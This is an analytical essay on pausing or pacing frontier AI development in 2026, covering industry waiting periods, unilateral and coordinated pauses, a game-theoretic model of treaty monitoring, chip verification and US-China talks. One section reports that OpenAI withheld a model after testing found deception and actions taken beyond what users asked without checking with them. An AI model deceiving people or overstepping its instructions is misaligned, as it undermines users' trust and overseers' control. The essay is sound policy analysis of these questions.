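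In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

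That last question is close to Katja Grace's objection to racing. Amodei's two fears are hard to hold strongly at the same time, because the more likely it is that nobody can control the technology, the less it matters who builds it first.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, 16 days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had designed the model to do more complex tasks without human help, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In tests, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,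 said the company wanted its development to be safe internally as well as when it shipped models to users.

OpenAI held back alone, without waiting for promises from its competitors. This counts against the strongest form of the race argument, in which holding back alone is always too risky for a company.

However, OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is weak evidence that companies would pause on an early warning. Its testers had already found the faults, so the company was acting on demonstrated problems rather than a suspicion. Safety and commercial interest also roughly aligned, because customers don't want a model that deceives them. OpenAI kept developing other models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

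### How much time the voluntary steps gain

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

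Anthropic also took two steps by itself, adopting a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

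In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives median estimates of how long these steps would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
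| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

For the first row, Lifland assumes that Anthropic keeps its waiting period the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. For the second, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

He expects the six-week training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when training starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. A waiting period, by contrast, interferes with the research itself, and does so with each new model.

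Six weeks may still be a sacrifice for Anthropic, because it is half the lead if a competitor is three months behind. Slowing down alone can therefore hurt the company that does it and do very little for everyone else, as opponents of unilateral restraint predict. Better security and alignment work during those weeks could be worth more than the delay, but Lifland's estimate doesn't measure that.

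These numbers also look small compared with the extra year or two Amodei wants. A 14-day wait would gain about a month at most, and even the 60-to-90-day version would gain less than half a year. Most of the time would have to come from the fifth element of his law, the pacing of the most capable models.

Outsiders can't easily tell how voluntary the training delay was. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another, Roger Dearnaley, replied that the company was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The embedded evaluators might settle such questions.

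Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. But he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, though he thinks the effect is weaker.

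### Should the United States pause first?

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

A week later, on 6 December, Amodei was a little more open to a pause. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he opposed a unilateral American pause but supported trying for a global one, although he rated the chances of China joining as "very low". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubted a halt agreed between several countries would last.

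Amodei thinks a general slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and hold China back with security measures and controls on chip exports. They would also limit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. China would slow down because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

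Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks it will take many years, even with AI helping with the research. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States can't get the risk very low without China and may as well start by trying to win China over. If Amodei is right, the United States could get a useful part of the time it needs by using its lead carefully.

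An American pause of two or three months for negotiation probably wouldn't lose the lead. Epoch AI's estimate of that lead and Gan's model of how fast a follower catches up each support this, though both are rough. The United States might lose its lead if the pause dragged on because nobody wanted to declare the talks a failure.

It is less clear that China would take the signal seriously. The United States and Britain eventually matched the Soviet halt in nuclear testing, which was fairly easy to observe. The American renunciation of biological weapons was harder to observe, and it failed to convince at least one senior manager in the Soviet programme. An AI pause would need to be easy to observe, like the halt in testing, so the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies could also be useful to Lifland's plan.

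Amodei expects China to restrain itself. If the Communist Party fears AI for its own reasons, the United States has less need to pause first as a signal, but it also has less to fear from pausing.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Some of the same arguments apply to a single company. In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which people who think their AI company is endangering the world stop working on AI at once and publicly explain why. According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety.

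His last resort, "plan C", is for those companies to race ahead, build a dangerous system with as long a lead as possible, and then use the lead to make it safe. The appendix to Anthropic's policy also treats a lead as time to work on safety.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that plan C is in practice what the most aggressive technologists want. Plan C's supporters and these technologists both believe they are the good side and should therefore accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the burden of proof lies on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone, although he thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears.

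Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a more useful reply by changing the proposal. In his version, a company stops capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products so that it doesn't have to dismiss them. If the pause fails to persuade others, the company resumes training. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

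A simple calculation shows how much the right to resume matters. Dearnaley suggests that a company might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. For illustration, this example also assumes that the chance is 90% if everyone pauses, and that a failed pause reduces the company's chance of finishing first by a quarter. The table shows how likely others must be to follow, at a minimum, for stopping to be better than racing.

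| Company's chance of finishing first if it races | If it stops for good | If it resumes when nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 22% | 7% |
| 2 in 3 | 44% | 17% |
| Certain | 67% | 33% |

With three evenly matched companies, a temporary pause by one of them is worth trying even if the chance that the others will join is only about 1 in 14. A pause is harder to justify for a company that is sure to win. If the company is no safer than its rivals, as Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic might suggest, it should pause whenever there is any chance that others will follow.

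Irving also doubts that getting a company to promise "we will pause if the others do" is easier than getting it to pause. The promise would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies rarely do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because the company must decide whether the others have really followed before it resumes. But by then it has already paused, which at least gives its competitors something to respond to.

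## What rivals would need in order to pause together

If all the main competitors pause at once, nobody falls behind, so the race argument no longer applies. But any of them could then get ahead by continuing in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. A coordinated pause therefore answers the race argument only if each party can detect a secret advance and respond before the cheater gains much from it.

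### How long an agreement can hold

Gan models a joint pause by the leading AI power and a follower six months behind, as well as a pause by the leader alone. In the joint pause, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research. In the main scenario, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, barely lower than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries go on to finish, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

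Gan then asks whether either government would keep its word, and gives each the following payoffs for illustration:

| | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

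Suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme with probability *p*, in time for the other country to restart its own. If they do, the cheater gets only the 1.0 from an open race. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 - 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than complying once *p* reaches about 32%.

The time available is the response window, from the start of the secret advance until the cheater catches up. If inspectors would make *m* discoveries a month on average and the window is *w* months, the probability *p* of a discovery within the window is 1 - e^(-*mw*), and reaching 32% requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race, so *m* can't exceed 0.056 and the window must be at least 6.9 months. In general, an agreement is possible only if each country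 gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

The window shrinks during the pause even though neither country's models improve. Both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. After 18.9 months, the window is shorter than the required 6.9 months.

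| Assumption changed | Window needed (months) | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with checks | 5.4 | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.9 | Never |

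Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. After month 31.8, a cheater could no longer catch up before the pause ends, so the agreement does not break down at month 31.8.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, because a government that expects the other to cheat does best to cheat too. Adequate monitoring therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The deterrent is also weak, since a country that cheated would have a 32% chance of being discovered in time and would succeed about two times in three. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

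Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the leader's 12-month response window. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario. The model leaves out false alarms and the cost of inspectors learning military secrets. It also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a serious loss, although in the main scenario the leader would still finish first after restarting. If governments believed a race was as dangerous as that scenario implies, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused after catching a cheater. Its threat to restart would then not be credible, and cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

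The dates are therefore not forecasts, and they are less reliable than the finding that a country can keep the same visible lead while losing the time it needs to respond. Negotiators could slow this loss by limiting new chips as well as research.

### Two proposed agreements

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would impose three main restrictions, possibly for decades:

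- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the limit is below what developers had already reached.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Scientists could not do research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

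The AI Futures Project published a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly until the pause, disclosing everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

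Plan A and the proposal by Scher and colleagues differ mainly in how capable AI becomes before development stops. Under Plan A, researchers could study much more advanced systems, which is what Amodei thinks would make a pause useful. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because once such AI exists, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. They also doubt that anyone can predict when a model will become dangerous.

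### What inspectors could check

AI chips are the easiest thing to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that advanced AI needs enormous computing power and that large data centres are easier to detect than algorithms or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could visit the centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Inspectors could start immediately if countries let them in.

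Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because inspectors have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special monitoring hardware.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% might still matter. In Gan's main scenario, the follower catches up with the leader within a year, even though its own research is equivalent to using only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. It does so mostly by learning from the leader.

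Better training methods could also defeat a limit on computing power. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in three days. They therefore want to restrict research, though they think such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is feasible only because so few people have the necessary skills, perhaps a few thousand to tens of thousands.

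In August 2026, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argued that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Barnett's main concerns are these:

- Smugglers and ordinary sales spread chips to places where nobody can trace them.
- Developers learn to train large models on many small, scattered clusters.
- Someone trains a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the result, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.
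- Countries refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes.

Barnett thinks governments should start tracking chips now because nobody will recognize the point of no return in advance. This is an argument about option value, but here governments preserve the option to pause by acting early, which they can do without pausing anything.

Inspectors have much less to count in biology. A few people can do dangerous work in an ordinary laboratory, the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock. Countries negotiated for years over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheaters. A pause in biology therefore has to rely more on funders, journals and colleagues. AI could become similarly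 hard to inspect if training a dangerous model ever takes only a few chips.

### Who would hold the power, and for how long?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This comparison is fair only if somebody can control a superintelligence. The agreement they propose would also start with an executive council of only the United States and China, leaving every other country dependent on those two governments' decisions.

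Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the chip rules in Plan A. Chip factories, data centres and buyers such as Google would have to register and accept inspections, much as food producers do. This is a good defence for chips, but interviewing scientists about forbidden ideas is more intrusive than inspecting a factory. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants to spread power widely and keep it reversible, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But a critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Without them, the most powerful parties would probably decide.

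The draft treaty also has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and experts agree on the methods. As with the 1974 moratorium, someone would have to judge when scientists had met the conditions, and people who feared the technology could always ask for more evidence. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it if the work goes well.

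Supporters of Plan A prefer a planned restart to a permanent pause. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a politically worse time, and that a successful secret project becomes more likely the longer the pause lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that chips accumulating during a slowdown could make later progress faster and more dangerous. But Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, tight limits on new chips, or both.

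### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried to stop a race of this kind before it was fully under way. In March 1946, American advisers including Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The plan was an early attempt to guarantee that countries would have time to respond if one of them cheated. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail, but if no country could legally do this work by itself, any national plant that inspectors found would be proof of cheating. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that seizing one would alert the others without giving the country that seized it a decisive lead.

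Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations that June. He added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because it needed Soviet consent.

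Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build bombs even after disposing of the ones they had. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb the previous August and was unlikely to accept permanent inferiority. An agreement is also fragile in Gan's model when the leader expects to win a race. If the leader expects 60% of the control that comes from winning instead of 50%, cooperation is possible only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from cooperating.

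The failure is little evidence about whether inspections would have worked, since none ever began. Barnett points to the later START treaties, in which the two superpowers accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. By then both had enormous arsenals, and neither had to stop while far behind. China is only months behind in AI, so it is at less of a disadvantage than the Soviet Union was in 1946. Governments that believe the warning about AI also have a reason to cooperate that governments lacked in 1946, since an AI nobody can control would threaten its builder too.

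### How far governments had gone by December 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to regular talks on AI as well as the hotline for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

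In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks involve no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

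Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders reached a wider agreement on AI safety, but that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

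The hotline could help in an accident that both governments want to contain. It is much less useful for enforcing a pause, because a cheating government would not report itself. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

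Britain wants a broader agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would ask for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). It would not require a pause. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes how hard it is to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight schedule.

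None of these measures lets one country count another's chips. Barnett suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. Neither would have to slow down to do this, and each could check at least the locations against its own satellite images.
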